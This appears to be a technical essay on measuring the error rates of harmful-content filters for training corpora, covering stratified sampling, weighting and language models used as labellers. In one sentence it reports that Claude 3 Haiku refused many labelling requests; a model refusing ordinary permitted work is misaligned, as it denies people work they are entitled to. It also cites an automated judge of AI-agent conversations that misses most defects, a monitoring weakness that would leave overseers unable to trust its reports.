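Suppose 45,000 of the unflagged documents score just below the threshold and 4% of them are harmful, while the other 860,000 have lower scores and only 0.05% are harmful. The classifier then misses about 2,230 documents in all. The best division of a fixed number of labels is Neyman allocation, which gives each band labels in proportion to

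number of texts in the band × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the share of harmful texts in the band. Large bands get more labels, and so do bands where the answer varies more from text to text. The table shows how four ways of dividing 1,600 labels affect the standard error of the estimated number of missed documents.

| Division | Labels just below threshold | Labels at lower scores | Standard error |
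|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 80 | about 1,520 | 1,120 |
| Equal | 800 | 800 | 750 |
| Neyman | 500 | 1,100 | 700 |
| Heavily skewed | 1,400 | 200 | 1,380 |

With Neyman allocation, 1,600 labels give about the same precision as 4,100 random ones. A builder who also used it for the flagged documents could measure recall to within 10 points with about 7,400 labels, well under half the number that random sampling requires. But putting too many of the labels where misses are most likely makes the estimate less precise, as the last row shows, because each of the few labels at lower scores then represents thousands of documents, and one harmful text among them changes the estimate greatly.

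Neyman allocation depends on the share of harmful texts in each band, which is what the audit is meant to estimate. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, call it generally infeasible for this reason. A builder could label a small pilot sample first, or guess the shares from the calibration curve on comments. A poor guess would make the estimate less precise but wouldn't bias it, so using comments is safe here, though it wasn't when their labels had to stand in for labels on papers. An equal split is nearly as good in this example and needs no guess.

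### Undoing the unequal sampling

A sample that favours some texts doesn't resemble the corpus, so each label needs a weight equal to one divided by the text's chance of selection (Horvitz–Thompson weighting). In the audit of scientific documents, each labelled flagged document represents 237.5 documents (95,000 ÷ 400), and each labelled unflagged one represents about 566.

Without these weights, the 2,000 labels would give a false positive rate of 387 ÷ 1,983, or 19.5%, more than double the correct estimate. Recall would be 13 ÷ 17, or 76%, instead of 58%. The weights should multiply the counts of texts, not the rates calculated within each band. Recall is zero in every band below the threshold and 100% in every band above it, so averaging those figures would not measure the classifier's recall.

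A small weight can be as informative as a large one. In *Counting the Uncounted*, the one pregnancy the model missed represents 4.9 reports, while the 27 correctly rejected reports represent about 1,477. These weights differ because the researchers deliberately sampled more of the reports where they expected mistakes.

Every text needs a nonzero chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for texts that could never be selected. This matters most for harm that a comment classifier doesn't recognise. A paper with dangerous technical instructions but no abusive language could score near zero, and a builder who labelled only texts near the threshold would never find it.

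Even a band that gets many labels can leave a lot of doubt. With Neyman allocation, the builder would expect to find about 20 harmful documents among the 500 labels just below the threshold, and probably none or one among the 1,100 labels at lower scores. If the builder finds none at the lower scores, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of about 2,350 harmful documents there, more than the estimated total of misses. Score bands greatly reduce the expected error, but they offer less protection against a classifier that fails to recognize some kinds of harm. Also dividing the texts by field of study or a list of technical terms, for example, helps the builder search for those kinds of harm.

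### How much score bands have saved in practice

*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) compared random sampling with sampling 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands, using a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages in notes of meetings with firms. Both methods gave the right recall on average (about 95%), but the spread of the estimates was 0.034 with random sampling and 0.014 with score bands. The classifier separated wage paragraphs from the rest very well, and most wage paragraphs scored above 0.9. A comment classifier would probably do this less well on court opinions, so score bands would save fewer labels.

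In simulations by Wu and Resnick, better classifier scores gave more precise estimates of prevalence. They labelled up to 200 items from each of ten score bands, then estimated a prevalence whose true value was 20%. The 95% interval was about 1 percentage point wide with a strong classifier and about 3 points wide with a weak one. A random sample of the same size would give an interval about 3.4 points wide, so the weak classifier helped only a little. They used a fitted calibration curve instead of weights, and in one of their four simulations the interval just missed the true value. This is a reason to prefer plain weights when there are enough labels.

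Marsigli and Lopez de Haro combine score bands with unequal sampling inside each band. They measure the benefit as relative efficiency, the number of random labels that one label from their design replaces. On images of handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, their method reached a relative efficiency of 9.0 with 100 labels. On credit records it reached 1.4. On a set of breast cancer records, choosing records by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling (0.92), and adding bands raised this to 1.65. None of their datasets were text, and they estimated the overall error rate, so the gains for miss rates on text could differ.

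The largest working example is at Pinterest, which estimates each day what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). The chance of selecting an item for labeling is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score plus a small constant, which keeps even low-scoring items eligible. The score affects only which items get labels, so a change in the scoring model makes the estimates less precise without biasing them.

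A corpus builder could use the same design with tokens in place of views to estimate the share of tokens that are harmful. In simulations, Dobi and colleagues found that letting the score influence selection moderately worked well, but the estimates became much worse when its influence was too strong. They advise checking both the number of violations found and the effective sample size, because a design can improve one while ruining the other.

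### Adding predictions to the labels

After an audit, the builder has a few thousand labels and a million unlabelled documents. Prediction-powered inference uses a model's predictions on all the documents to make the labelled estimate more precise:

estimate = labelled estimate + ω × (model's estimate on all texts − model's estimate on the labelled texts)

Suppose a second model predicts that 0.30% of all unflagged documents are harmful, but 0.40% of the 1,600 labelled ones. The sample seems to contain, by chance, a larger share of harmful documents than the full set, so the estimate of 0.25% should be lowered. With ω = 0.5, it falls by half of the 0.10-point difference, to 0.20%. If the model's predictions are all too high by the same amount, the error cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. The builder calculates ω from the data, and ω is close to zero if the predictions are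 unrelated to the labels.

The method originally covered quantities such as averages and regression coefficients. Zou and colleagues extended it to true and false positive rates. They treat the model's predictions as scores, estimate the error rates with the earlier formulas that need only scores, and use the labels to correct for poor calibration.

An audit also meets the conditions that a set of labelled comments could not. The sampling probabilities are known because the builder chose them, and every paper had some chance of selection. Zou and colleagues allow these probabilities to differ, so the method works with score bands.

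In their example with real data, they used density as a crude classifier of red and white wines. They revealed each wine's true colour with a probability of 0.2 or 0.3, depending on its quality rating, and used a second model to predict the unrevealed colours. The standard error of the true positive rate fell from 0.026 to 0.012, and that of the false positive rate from 0.011 to 0.005. Halving a standard error would otherwise take about four times as many labels. Labelling every wine would have made the estimates only slightly more precise.

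The second model predicted the colour of wine almost perfectly. Harm in scientific papers is much harder to predict, so the gain would be smaller. Zou and colleagues show that the classifier under test can supply the predictions instead of a second model. But sampling by score band already uses the information in the classifier's scores, so a builder who has done that should expect little further gain from using those scores again, and more from using a different model.

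The guarantee that predictions won't make the estimate worse also holds only for large samples. A miss rate is measured only on harmful documents, so 1,600 documents with four harmful ones are a small sample for estimating it.

### When the shift could be anything

Everything so far concerns one audit design at a time. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) ask how many target labels any method needs when the texts, the labels and the relation between them may all have changed.

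They study classifiers that return several possible labels when unsure. Each class gets its own score threshold, set so that the answer includes the right label for, say, 90% of the examples in that class. As with error rates, labelled source data and unlabelled target data alone can't determine these thresholds. Finding the thresholds to within ε takes a number of labelled target examples per class proportional to

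log(number of classes) ÷ ε²

Han and colleagues prove that this many labels are enough if the scores are reasonably spread out near the threshold. They also prove that no method using a fixed, equal number of labels per class can succeed with fewer, apart from a constant factor.

The result concerns estimating the score below which 10% of a class falls. Estimating a miss rate is the inverse problem, because it means finding the share of harmful texts that falls below a given score. The number of labeled harmful texts needed therefore also scales with 1 ÷ ε², where ε is the margin of error. In the worst case, a margin of 5 percentage points requires about 400 harmful texts, and a margin of 1 point requires about 10,000.

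To collect these from a random stream, the builder must read roughly 1 ÷ prevalence texts for each harmful one. At a prevalence of 0.5%, 400 harmful texts require about 75,000 labels. Finding 10,000 harmful texts would require nearly two million, twice as many documents as the collection contains. Score bands reduce the number of texts the builder must read to find each harmful one, but not the number of harmful texts needed. The proof doesn't cover methods that choose each new text based on earlier labels, so these might do better.

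Their experiments suggest that a very small audit can be worse than relying on the source data. On a video dataset with 60 kinds of human action, thresholds set with 19 target labels per class protected the weakest classes less well than thresholds set with source data. The target labels did better once there were about 42 per class. When the videos came from a different sensor system, however, the source thresholds failed almost completely for the weakest class, and there was no way to tell beforehand from the source thresholds which result to expect.

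### What to sample in each genre

The same arithmetic applies to every genre, but the useful divisions and the instructions for annotators differ.

| Genre | Divide the texts by | What the annotators need |
|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | Score band and decade | The surrounding paragraph, and separate labels for quoted and direct language |
| Scientific papers | Score band and field | A rule for texts that discuss abuse or anatomy, and a specialist if technical hazards count |
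| Fiction | Score band, and dialogue or narration | Enough of the scene to see who is speaking, and a separate label for depictions |
| Historical print | Score band, language, period and scan quality | An image of the page, since the scanned text may be unreadable |
| Code | Source files or developers' talk, then score band | The whole thread for talk, and a statement of whether malicious programs count |

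Annotators can see more context than the classifier does, but they should judge the same unit. If the filter deletes individual sentences, an audit that labels whole documents won't measure the filter's error rate. When the unit is a whole document, long texts are expensive to label because an annotator has to read all of a paper before marking it harmless.

Sampling many sentences from a few books is inefficient because sentences from one novel resemble each other, so each additional one adds less information. To account for this, survey statisticians divide the number of labels by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of sentences per book and ρ is the correlation between sentences from the same book. With 100 sentences from each of ten novels and a correlation of only 0.05, 1,000 labels give about as much information as labels on 170 independent sentences. Sampling one sentence from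 each of 1,000 novels would avoid this loss.

### A labelled audit of web filters

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran an audit close to the kind a corpus builder needs. They tested four filters and three guard models on sentences that mention gender or regional origin, taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The filters were a list of slurs, a list of sexual terms, the FastText classifier from Dolma, and HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on banned Reddit forums. The guard models were Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard.

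Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and answered "Would you remove this document?" They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that the guard models flagged. For example, the Dolma classifier flagged a sentence about scraping rough skin off a wart to examine it, and the students would have kept it.

The first figure implies that only 11.5% of the filters' flags in the sample were correct. The precision across the corpus may differ, because the researchers deliberately oversampled sentences on which the filters and guard models disagreed, and the paper reports no weights to correct for this. Suppose annotators would keep 95% of the flagged sentences on which the systems disagree and 60% of those on which they agree. If disagreements make up 80% of the flagged sentences in the sample but 40% in the corpus, annotators would keep 88%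 of the flagged sentences in the sample but only 74% in the corpus.

The 88.5% is therefore probably too high, but the correction might be small because the systems disagree often. The researchers know how many sentences in the full collection show each pattern of agreement, which is all they would need to calculate the weights. Even the corrected figure would apply only to sentences that mention gender or origin.

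Among sentences that had already triggered at least one of the four filters, the list of sexual terms flagged 76.8% of those that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention cisgender people. Because of that selection, neither figure measures how often the list flags such sentences in web text overall.

### When annotators disagree

The two students gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.46. If they were about equally strict, these two numbers imply that each wanted to remove about 17% of the sentences. They agreed on removing about 9% and disagreed about another 15%. So about 9% of the sentences count as harmful if removal takes two votes, and about 24% if it takes one.

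A human reader would therefore also look like a poor classifier. If one student's answers counted as the truth, the other would have a miss rate of about 45% and a false positive rate of about 9%. Many of these sentences were chosen because automated systems disagreed about them, so people would presumably agree more on ordinary text. Still, a classifier's 40% miss rate is hard to interpret without knowing how a second annotator would have scored on the same texts.

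Suppose two annotators had read every text in the audit of scientific documents and agreed, after discussion, on the 13 and 4 harmful documents. Their separate votes might have looked like this.

| Rule for "harmful" | Flagged, of 400 | Unflagged, of 1,600 | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both annotators | 10 | 2 | 9.3% | 32% |
| After discussion | 13 | 4 | 9.2% | 42% |
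| Either annotator | 30 | 12 | 8.9% | 49% |

The false positive rate hardly changes, because disputed texts are a tiny share of the harmless ones. The miss rate changes by 17 points, and labelling more documents wouldn't reduce that difference. A builder can only choose a rule and justify it, or report the miss rate under each.

Plain mistakes have a similar effect. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of items break a rule and a language model labelling them wrongly marks 0.1% of the harmless ones, about half of the violations it finds are false. The same arithmetic applies to people. An annotator with that error rate would wrongly mark an average of 1.6 of the 1,600 unflagged documents as harmful, which could account for 1.6 of the 4 apparent misses. Overlooking a tenth of the harmful documents would matter much less.

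The easiest way to improve the audit is therefore to have someone else reread the 17 documents marked harmful, starting with the 4 that the classifier passed. Each of those 4 stands for 566 documents, and if 2 of them turned out to be harmless, the estimated miss rate would fall from 42% to 27%. Some documents marked harmless also need a second reading, because rereading only the harmful ones can't find harmful documents that were mistakenly marked harmless.

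## Can a language model supply the labels?

Even with score bands, measuring recall on the scientific documents to within ten points took about 7,400 human labels. A large language model can produce that many in hours, and Dobi and colleagues report that its labels cost Pinterest about 95% less than human labels. Many builders therefore have a large model label a sample, train a small classifier on those labels, and test it against more labels from the same model. The small classifier then scores the whole corpus, because using the large model would cost too much. Some projects combine human and model labels. For the biological threat filter in *Deep Ignorance*, experts labelled the scientific documents and a language model labelled the general text.

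### Celadon

Arnett and colleagues used a language model to label the training data for Celadon, a classifier they built after an off-the-shelf one did badly on historical print. People scored 15 passages from American newspapers from 0 to 3 for violence and for several kinds of prejudice. A 0 covers text that mentions violence or stereotypes objectively, and a 3 covers text that calls for violence or openly promotes hatred. The researchers refined a prompt against these scores, then had Llama 3.1 label two million passages in nine languages. They trained Celadon on 640,808 of them and tested it on about 133,000 others. Celadon scores 100,000 passages in five minutes, while Llama takes almost three and a half hours.

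Celadon gave the same score as Llama on 80% to 98.5% of the test passages, depending on the kind of harm. Agreement was highest for prejudice about disability, where 97.9% of the training passages had a score of 0, so a program that always answered 0 would do about as well. The researchers prefer weighted accuracy, which adjusts for this imbalance. It ranged from 0.697 for disability to 0.745 for violence.

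These figures all measure agreement with Llama, not with people. If Llama mislabels a passage and Celadon gives it the same label, Celadon is scored as correct. Celadon's accuracy by human standards could be higher or lower than 0.70–0.75, and nobody knows which, because the researchers couldn't afford to have people check Llama's labels.

Llama's labels can be compared with human judgment only on the 15 newspaper passages, so they are unchecked for books and other languages. Even if Llama had matched the people on all 15, it could still be wrong on up to about 18% of similar passages. At least two of the human notes are also mistaken, because they comment on an outdated word for Chinese people that doesn't appear in the passage.

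The results depended on which model did the labelling. Claude 3 Haiku refused most often and tended to score too high, while GPT-3.5 tended to score too low. The researchers chose Llama 3.1 because its scores were closest to the human ones and anyone can download it. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the models' scores but did not bring them closer to the human scores.

Llama's scores still differed from people's on one of the two passages that the paper compares in full. For a news report of a drunken brawl in a grocery store, people gave a 2 for prejudice about origin and 0 for everything else. Llama gave a 3 for origin, a 3 for race and a 2 for violence. Arnett and colleagues found that Llama was very sensitive to any description of violence, so the labels used to train Celadon have the same fault that the team disliked in the old classifier.

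Llama's written reasons contain misreadings too. One passage attacks Catholic convents and demands that the state free any woman who wants to leave and marry. Llama gave it a 3 for sexism and, in its explanation, misread the women as leaving prison. Someone building a classifier might well want to flag the passage for its hostility to Catholics, but a classifier trained on such labels may learn to flag text for the wrong reason.

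Other projects can also reuse the labels under a different definition. *Apertus* trained its toxicity classifiers partly on this dataset and counted any total score above 0 as harmful, whereas Arnett and colleagues treat most totals up to 3 as "no toxicity". Their human annotators gave a newspaper account of a child's death a 1 for violence and noted that it was "not toxic or offensive", but the *Apertus* rule would label it harmful.

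### HarmFormer

Mendu and colleagues tested their labelling model more thoroughly, using the 491 expert-labelled web pages, where pages that only discuss a harmful subject don't count as toxic. They wrote a detailed prompt for GPT-4o, had it label three million web pages, and trained a small classifier called HarmFormer on about 253,000 of them. The table gives GPT-4o's results against the experts' labels and HarmFormer's results against GPT-4o's labels.

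| Kind of toxic page | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall | HarmFormer precision | HarmFormer recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Misinformation and bias | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Sexual | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Self-harm | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Any | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

HarmFormer's overall F1 of 0.85 isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 0.83, because HarmFormer was scored against GPT-4o's labels and GPT-4o against the experts' labels. On self-harm, HarmFormer agrees closely with GPT-4o, which was wrong about 41% of the pages it marked (though the experts found only 12 toxic pages of this kind). On hate and violence, GPT-4o found 61% of the pages the experts called toxic, and HarmFormer found 44% of those GPT-4o called toxic. Multiplying the two rates suggests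 that HarmFormer might catch only about 27% of the pages the experts would call toxic, plus any it caught that GPT-4o missed.

The paper doesn't report HarmFormer's score on the 491 pages. It reports one test against human labels, on 1,680 short texts that OpenAI released. HarmFormer's F1 there was 0.73, compared with 0.80 for the GPT-4o prompt and 0.66 for Perspective. The published figures imply that HarmFormer wrongly flagged about 21% of the harmless texts, GPT-4o 16% and Perspective 5%. HarmFormer caught 84% of the harmful texts and GPT-4o 91%, compared with 55% for Perspective.

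GPT-4o's measured recall on the 491 pages is probably too high, because a different GPT-4o prompt had selected the candidates. That prompt cut a million pages to about 50,000, and any toxic page it missed could not reach the experts. The researchers had tested the prompt on about 200 pages found by searching for harmful topics, and it flagged every toxic one, but the pages found by such a search are likely to be the obvious ones.

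The results also apply only to one pairing of model and prompt. With the same prompt, Gemini 2 Flash had an F1 of 0.64, Gemma 2 had 0.35, and a 32-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek's R1 had 0.06, because it found only 3% of the toxic pages. A builder who switches models has to test the labeller again.

### When the labeller's errors swamp the answer

In the audit of scientific documents, 0.25% of the unflagged documents were harmful. Suppose a language model catches 90% of these but wrongly marks 2% of harmless documents. The share it reports as harmful is

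0.0025 × 0.90 + 0.9975 × 0.02 = 0.0222

or 2.2%, almost nine times the true share. The estimated number of misses rises from about 2,260 to about 20,000. If the model makes errors at the same rates on flagged documents, the classifier's estimated miss rate is 81%, when the true figure is 42%. Having the model label more documents doesn't help, since nine out of ten of its marks will still be wrong.

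This labeller overstates the share of harmful texts in any collection where that share is below about 17%. This break-even point comes from a formula from Dobi and colleagues, which divides the labeller's false positive rate by the sum of its false positive rate and miss rate (0.02 ÷ 0.12).

The Rogan–Gladen estimator can also correct a labeller's reports, if the builder uses the labeller's recall and false positive rate instead of the classifier's. Here it gives (0.0222 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02), or 0.25%, which is exactly right because we assumed the error rates. In practice the builder has to estimate them, and small errors in the estimates can change the result a lot. If the builder uses a false positive rate of 2% but the labeller's rate on these documents is really 2.2%, the corrected share is 0.48%, and if the rate is 1.7%, the corrected share is negative.

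Dobi and colleagues give the variance of the corrected share θ:

Var(θ) ≈ [Var(reported share) + θ² · Var(recall) + (1 − θ)² · Var(false positive rate)] ÷ (recall − false positive rate)²

When θ is 0.0025, the recall term almost vanishes and the false positive term keeps nearly its full size, so the builder needs human labels mostly on harmless texts. Estimating the true share to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 97,000 human labels, even with unlimited labels from the model. Without the model, people could reach the same precision by labelling about 9,600 random unflagged documents. Using a model with a 2% false positive rate therefore multiplies the human labelling by about ten. If the rate were 0.1%, about 4,700 human labels would be enough, about half the number needed without the model.

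Prediction-powered inference avoids most of this loss, because it gives the model's labels little weight when they predict the human labels poorly. It is simpler to have people read every document the model marks as harmful. Out of 20,000 unflagged documents, the model would mark about 444, and people would find about 45 truly harmful ones among them. Dividing by the model's recall of 90% gives 50 documents, or 0.25%. A wrong figure for recall causes a smaller error with this method. If recall were really 70%, people would find about 35 harmful documents, and dividing by 90% would give an estimate of about 0.19%.

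Neither method can correct for a labeller that finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an automated judge that looks for defects in conversations with AI agents and detects about a fifth of the known kinds of defects. In one test the judge reported no defects at all, so the correction had no detections to work from. The paper roughly estimates that when such a judge reports defects in 10% of cases, the true share is between 29% and 56%.

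Mendu and colleagues' estimates for web text also depend on an unknown false positive rate. GPT-4o marked 2.1% of pages in C4 as toxic. Given its recall of 79%, the corrected share is 2.7% if it marks no harmless pages as toxic, 1.4% if it marks 1% of them and about 0.1% if it marks 2%. Its false positive rate was about 6% on the expert-labelled pages, but those were unusually difficult. The paper also reports toxic shares of 4.1% for Common Crawl and 3.9% for FineWeb, but it does not report accuracy against human labels for any of the three sources.

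### Why each genre needs its own check

Using a labeller's error rates on comments to correct its labels on novels assumes that it makes mistakes equally often on both, and the same assumption failed for the classifiers.

Error rates can change a lot even between similar texts. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compared labels from gpt-5-mini with human labels on texts that language models had written. Recall was 92% on both the original benchmark and a sample from an extended version. But the published counts imply that gpt-5-mini marked about 18% of the non-hateful texts as hate in the original and about 9% in the sample.

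At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues compared several models with a single trained reviewer, using experts' labels as the truth. Claude Opus 4.6 had a false positive rate 2.7 percentage points below the reviewer's under one policy and 2.1 points above it under another. The prompts also differed, so the policy may not be the only cause of this difference. A majority vote of three model labels came within two points of the reviewer's F1 on both policies, which is good enough for many purposes. Pinterest still has people label a random part of each day's sample, because a convenient test set may contain easier items than the real stream. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the labeller's false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the reported share, and in the example above the rate is nine-tenths of that share.

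No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared language models' harm labels with experts' labels for scientific papers, court opinions, source files or novels. The closest evidence comes from other labelling tasks on similar text.

For law, the results range from excellent to poor. In *LAMUS* (2026), a model and human annotators agreed on the role of 89.2% of sentences from American case law, slightly more often than the two annotators agreed with each other. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 200 expert-labelled examples from each of five datasets. Four general-purpose models, prompted directly, were right 84–87% of the time on contracts but only 43–47% on another legal dataset. Newer models would surely do better, but a 40-point gap between two legal tasks is a good reason not to infer accuracy on one from accuracy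 on the other. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.5, on human rights cases. The models' ratings correlated only weakly with people's (0.16 to 0.33), but the human ratings varied so little that these correlations are almost no evidence of how well the models performed.

On biomedical text, the same four models scored between 64% and 80%. A more recent study, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), had GPT-5.4 judge whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers made similar points. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 others. The researchers used these rates to correct its judgments on 65,704 pairs. Three errors in 94 are consistent with a false positive rate from about 1% to 9%, which may be tolerable when matches are common but would be useless for harm with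 a prevalence of 0.25%.

Familiar patterns can mislead models that look for malicious code, much as they mislead comment classifiers. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) found that the models treated ordinary network requests, installation files and file-writing commands as malicious. When the models had to name the specific signs of malice, 73.9% of the answers both missed real signs and added false ones.

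For fiction, whether a language model can supply the labels depends largely on whether it has to detect a depiction or interpret it. Abdelhalim and Regneri (2025), in *Automating Violence Detection and Categorization from Ancient Texts*, reached an F1 of up to 0.93 at finding descriptions of violence. That would suit a builder who counts every depiction as harmful, but one who exempts depictions needs a labeller that can tell whether the text endorses them. *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (2025) found that a related task, identifying narrators whom readers shouldn't trust, is very hard for models, even in short texts.

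A book's reputation can also affect the label. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude mentioned sexual content in 87.5% of their responses about restricted books, although only about 60–70% of those books contain any. A builder should therefore give the labeller the passage itself, preferably without the title.

*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) notes that earlier tests of language models as harm detectors almost all used single sentences, so the error rates from those tests may not apply to a whole paper or chapter.

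### Shared blind spots

So far we have assumed that the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. Suppose instead that the language model often mislabels the same anatomy papers that the classifier wrongly flags, so that it labels 20% of the harmless flagged documents as harmful but still only 2% of the harmless unflagged ones. The classifier's estimated precision is then 22%, when the true figure is 3.3%. Correcting for an average false positive rate of around 2–4% barely changes this estimate. The estimated miss rate is 49%, not far from the true 42%, but only because two large errors happen to offset each other.

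Mendu and colleagues found that most of HarmFormer's false positives were pages that only report hate or violence, and that such pages also misled GPT-4o. When both models wrongly flag a news report, a test against GPT-4o's labels counts HarmFormer's error as a correct answer. Older comment classifiers make the same mistake with quotations, so a language model's labels may be a poor test of them on the texts where a builder most needs one.

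Adding more language models helps less than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *JABER* (2026) therefore treats agreement between several models as evidence that either the label is right or the models share a bias. In *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026), three models sorted passages of privacy policies, and the kappa between them was 0.858. But on an older set of such passages with human labels, the kappa between the model labels and the human majority was only 0.629. The model labels were right on 81.3% of the passages where the annotators had all agreed and on 57.7% of the rest.

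Discussion between models can make them agree more than their accuracy warrants. Tseng and colleagues had three models compare their reasons and label again. Accuracy rose, and agreement became nearly perfect on every dataset, including the legal one where single models were usually wrong. But the models often failed to settle on the right answer even when one of them had started with it.

Some pipelines remove the evidence that would expose a shared error. *Shieldstral* (2026), which trains a safety classifier, deleted training examples whose original label disagreed with a language model's. Many of the deleted labels were probably wrong, but the correct ones could have been used to fix the language model's mistakes. In *CuratorKIT*, the language model receives only texts with middling Detoxify scores, so it can't correct Detoxify's error when Detoxify confidently passes a harmful text.

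A builder who has already done a human audit needs no new human labels to test whether the language model shares the classifier's errors. The audit of scientific documents contains 387 harmless documents that the classifier flagged and 1,596 that it passed. The builder has the language model label all of them and compares how often it marks each group as harmful. If it marks 77 of the 387 and 32 of the 1,596, the language model's false positive rate is 20% on flagged documents and 2% on the rest, and the builder has to correct the two groups separately.

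## What do the errors do to the trained model, and how should a builder respond?

In the audited example, a builder who deletes all 95,000 flagged scientific documents removes about 3,100 harmful documents and 91,900 harmless ones, and leaves another 2,260 harmful documents in the corpus. The share of harmful documents falls from 0.5% to 0.25%, and the corpus loses 9.2% of its harmless scientific documents. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the model would have learned from the deleted harmless documents and how much harm it can still learn from the harmful ones that remain.

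### Removing toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, ran the most direct experiment with a comment classifier. They scored the web pages in C4 with Perspective, deleted every page that scored above a threshold, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on the rest. They did this at five thresholds, then fine-tuned each model to answer questions from many fields. The table gives the change in score relative to a model trained on all the pages.

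| Pages deleted | Data kept | All questions | Biomedical | Academic | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% | −0.5% | +0.6% | +0.2% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% | −3.0% | +0.2% | −0.6% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% | −2.9% | +0.1% | +0.1% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% | −3.3% | −1.1% | −0.9% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% | −2.5% | −0.3% | −1.4% |

Stricter filtering lowered the average score slightly. Scores on biomedical questions fell early, dropping 3.0% when the filter had removed only 5% of the pages. Wrongly flagged medical pages could explain this drop, but so could chance, because the drop barely changed as the filter removed another third of the data.

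Which pages a filter removes seems to matter more than how many. When the researchers deleted the 54% of pages that a quality classifier rated worst, the average score rose by 0.7%. This counts against their suggestion that the models trained on Perspective-filtered pages may have done worse simply because they had less data. Perspective seems to remove pages that are more useful than average. The quality classifier also rated pages with high toxicity scores as better written than pages with low ones.

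The most heavily filtered models produced the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising toxicity. Models recognised it best when trained on data from an inverse filter, which deleted the 8% of pages with the lowest toxicity scores. A builder who wants a model to moderate comments therefore has a reason to keep abusive text in the corpus.

Longpre and colleagues had no human labels for these pages, and "toxic" means only that a page got a high score from Perspective. The losses in the table combine the effects of correct and incorrect flags, so they can't show how much damage the false positives did.

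The same study also removed whole sources from the Pile, a mixed corpus of books, papers, code, legal text and web pages. This is the closest anyone has come to testing what happens when a filter wrongly deletes a genre.

| Source removed | Share of the corpus | All questions | Questions from the same field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 7% | −2.7% | +1.0% |
| Biomedical papers (PubMed) | 15% | −1.2% | −5.8% |
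| Other academic papers | 13% | +0.2% | +2.2% |
| Legal text | 9% | −0.6% | None asked |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1% | None asked |

Books are a small part of the Pile, but removing them did more damage than removing any other source in the table. A filter that deletes every document with a flagged sentence would remove almost all novels, so it could cause a similar loss. Removing books also made the models less likely to produce toxic text, so filtering out novels does have a benefit. The small losses from removing legal text and code don't show that removing these sources is harmless, because the tests contained no questions about law and didn't require programming.

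In *Data, Data Everywhere*, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues at Nvidia (2024) looked at which web pages a comment classifier flags. They trained a classifier on 320,000 Jigsaw comments and tested it on 500 web documents that people had labelled. Its AUC was 0.83, meaning it scored a random toxic document above a random harmless one 83% of the time. Perspective's AUC was 0.85.

They also sorted pages by topic and by quality. Pages on "sensitive subjects", mostly news reports on topics such as war and protests, had the third-highest share of high-quality text of any topic, and the toxicity classifier gave many of them high scores. The quality labellers had instructions to mark any toxic text as low quality, so if the same pages scored high on both quality and toxicity, many of the toxicity flags were probably wrong. But the paper compares topics, not single pages, so the high-quality pages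 and the flagged ones could be different.

For the paper's best-known result on toxicity, the researchers grouped web pages by toxicity score and chose how often to sample from each group when training a model of 2 billion parameters. The model's average score on standard tests fell from 56.8 to 53.6. The researchers did not delete the toxic pages. The sampling method they recommend for English text spreads weight as evenly as possible between groups. If they used it here, it would have given rare toxic pages more weight than usual, and the fall would be weak evidence of how filtering affects test scores.

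In a second test, which is more useful to a builder, Parmar and colleagues selected web pages that resembled a target set of pages with both low toxicity and high quality. The model scored 55.6, compared with 54.9 without selection. Combining the two classifiers therefore reduced toxicity without lowering the score, although the gain in score is small enough to be noise.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

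Recent experiments mostly test removing a body of knowledge rather than abusive language. They measure classifier errors and their effects more carefully, and suggest that models tolerate false positives surprisingly well.

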